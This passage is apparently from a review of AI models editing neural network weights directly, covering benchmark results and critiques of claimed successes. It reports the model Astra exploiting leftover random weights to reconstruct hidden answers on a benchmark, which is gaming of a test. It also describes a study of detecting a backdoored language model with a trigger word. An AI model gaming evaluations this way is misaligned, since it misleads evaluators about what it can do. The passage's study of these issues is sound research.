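Suppose, for example, that two breeds have the weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) on two features, and a photograph of the first breed has the features (1, 0). Averaging the weights to (2, 2) lowers the first breed's score from 4 to 2, so a wrong class with a score of 3 would win. Taking the larger weight in each position gives (4, 4) and restores the score to 4. This rule passed on eight of the ten networks. Astra also found this rule and passed on eight of ten when the researchers told it that the features are never negative, which follows from the ReLU before the layer.

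In another task, Astra merged two classifiers after assuming that certain ReLU units never receive a negative input and so could be treated as linear. It tested one result on 36 images it had made, and the answers agreed on all of them, but on real photographs the merged network lost 13 percentage points of accuracy. In a similar task, Astra first proved from the signs of the weights that the inputs could never be negative, and it passed all 70 instances.

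Newer models make fewer such mistakes. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani retested 30 instances from ten tasks, chosen because GPT-6 Astra had done badly on them. It had passed 43%, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed 97%. On the 15 instances that involved unseen photographs, the number of passes rose from 1 to 14. Choosing instances where the older model did worst exaggerates the improvement, but the failures clearly aren't a fixed limit.

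### Larger networks and impossible edits

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) covers a wider range of network sizes, from controllers with 2,000 parameters to language models with 7 billion. It scores its 42 tasks from 0 to 1 and deducts points for damaging other abilities, changing many weights or using a lot of computation. The software reorders or rotates each network's hidden dimensions, in ways that don't change its function, to make memorized weights useless.

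| Track | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Read a network without running it | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Write a network from zero | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Fix a fault | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognize an impossible edit | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

All of these are lower bounds, because any run that the software flagged for a possible rule violation scored 0 until somebody reviewed it.

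An edit counts as impossible here if it requires knowledge the network never learned. The failed attempt to improve Gemma required such knowledge. Qwen had a problem that an edit could reduce. 93% of its answers ran out of space, mostly because it kept repeating itself, and Astra's edit lowered this share to 33%. Gemma rarely repeats itself, so it had no similar problem to fix. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as random guessing at telling fixable problems like Qwen's from missing knowledge like Gemma's.

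### What does a correct answer prove?

The edit to Qwen worked, but this is little evidence that Astra understood Qwen's weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the prompt had mentioned repetition as a possible problem. Astra compared short texts with and without repetition, found a direction in the activations that separated them, and changed the weights to push against it. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a known way of steering activations. Astra spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) used a standard optimization method to make this choice in a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights, so the choice evidently doesn't require understanding the network.

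A correct answer can also come from a leak. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, training had left a few weights at their random starting values. In one case, Astra used these weights to reconstruct the state of the random number generator, regenerated the network's starting weights and read off the hidden answers. The researchers excluded such solutions and rebuilt the tasks. On one task, which asked for the names of a classifier's shuffled outputs, Astra's passes then fell from four out of five to none.

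Even when the evidence comes from the trained weights, the explanation can be wrong. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could read the files but not run any code. It picked the poisoned model in ten attempts out of ten, each time because a few rare tokens had trained weights in that model only. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but their weights had probably been trained by the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. When the poisoning came after normal training, Astra was right seven times out of ten, which could easily be luck. It never found the trigger or described the behaviour, which a safety inspector would most need to know.

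Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani argue that many of Astra's successes are explainable because a person can follow and check the mathematics, but a technique that can be checked may still explain very little about the network. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier of cat and dog breeds to photographs with some of their colour values missing. The network stores how much the output of each of its 96 first-layer filters varied during training. Astra turned these numbers into 96 equations, solved them for the 78 unknown variances and covariances of the colour values, and used the result to estimate the missing colours. It passed 49 of 50 instances, but the equations don't explain how the network tells one breed from another.
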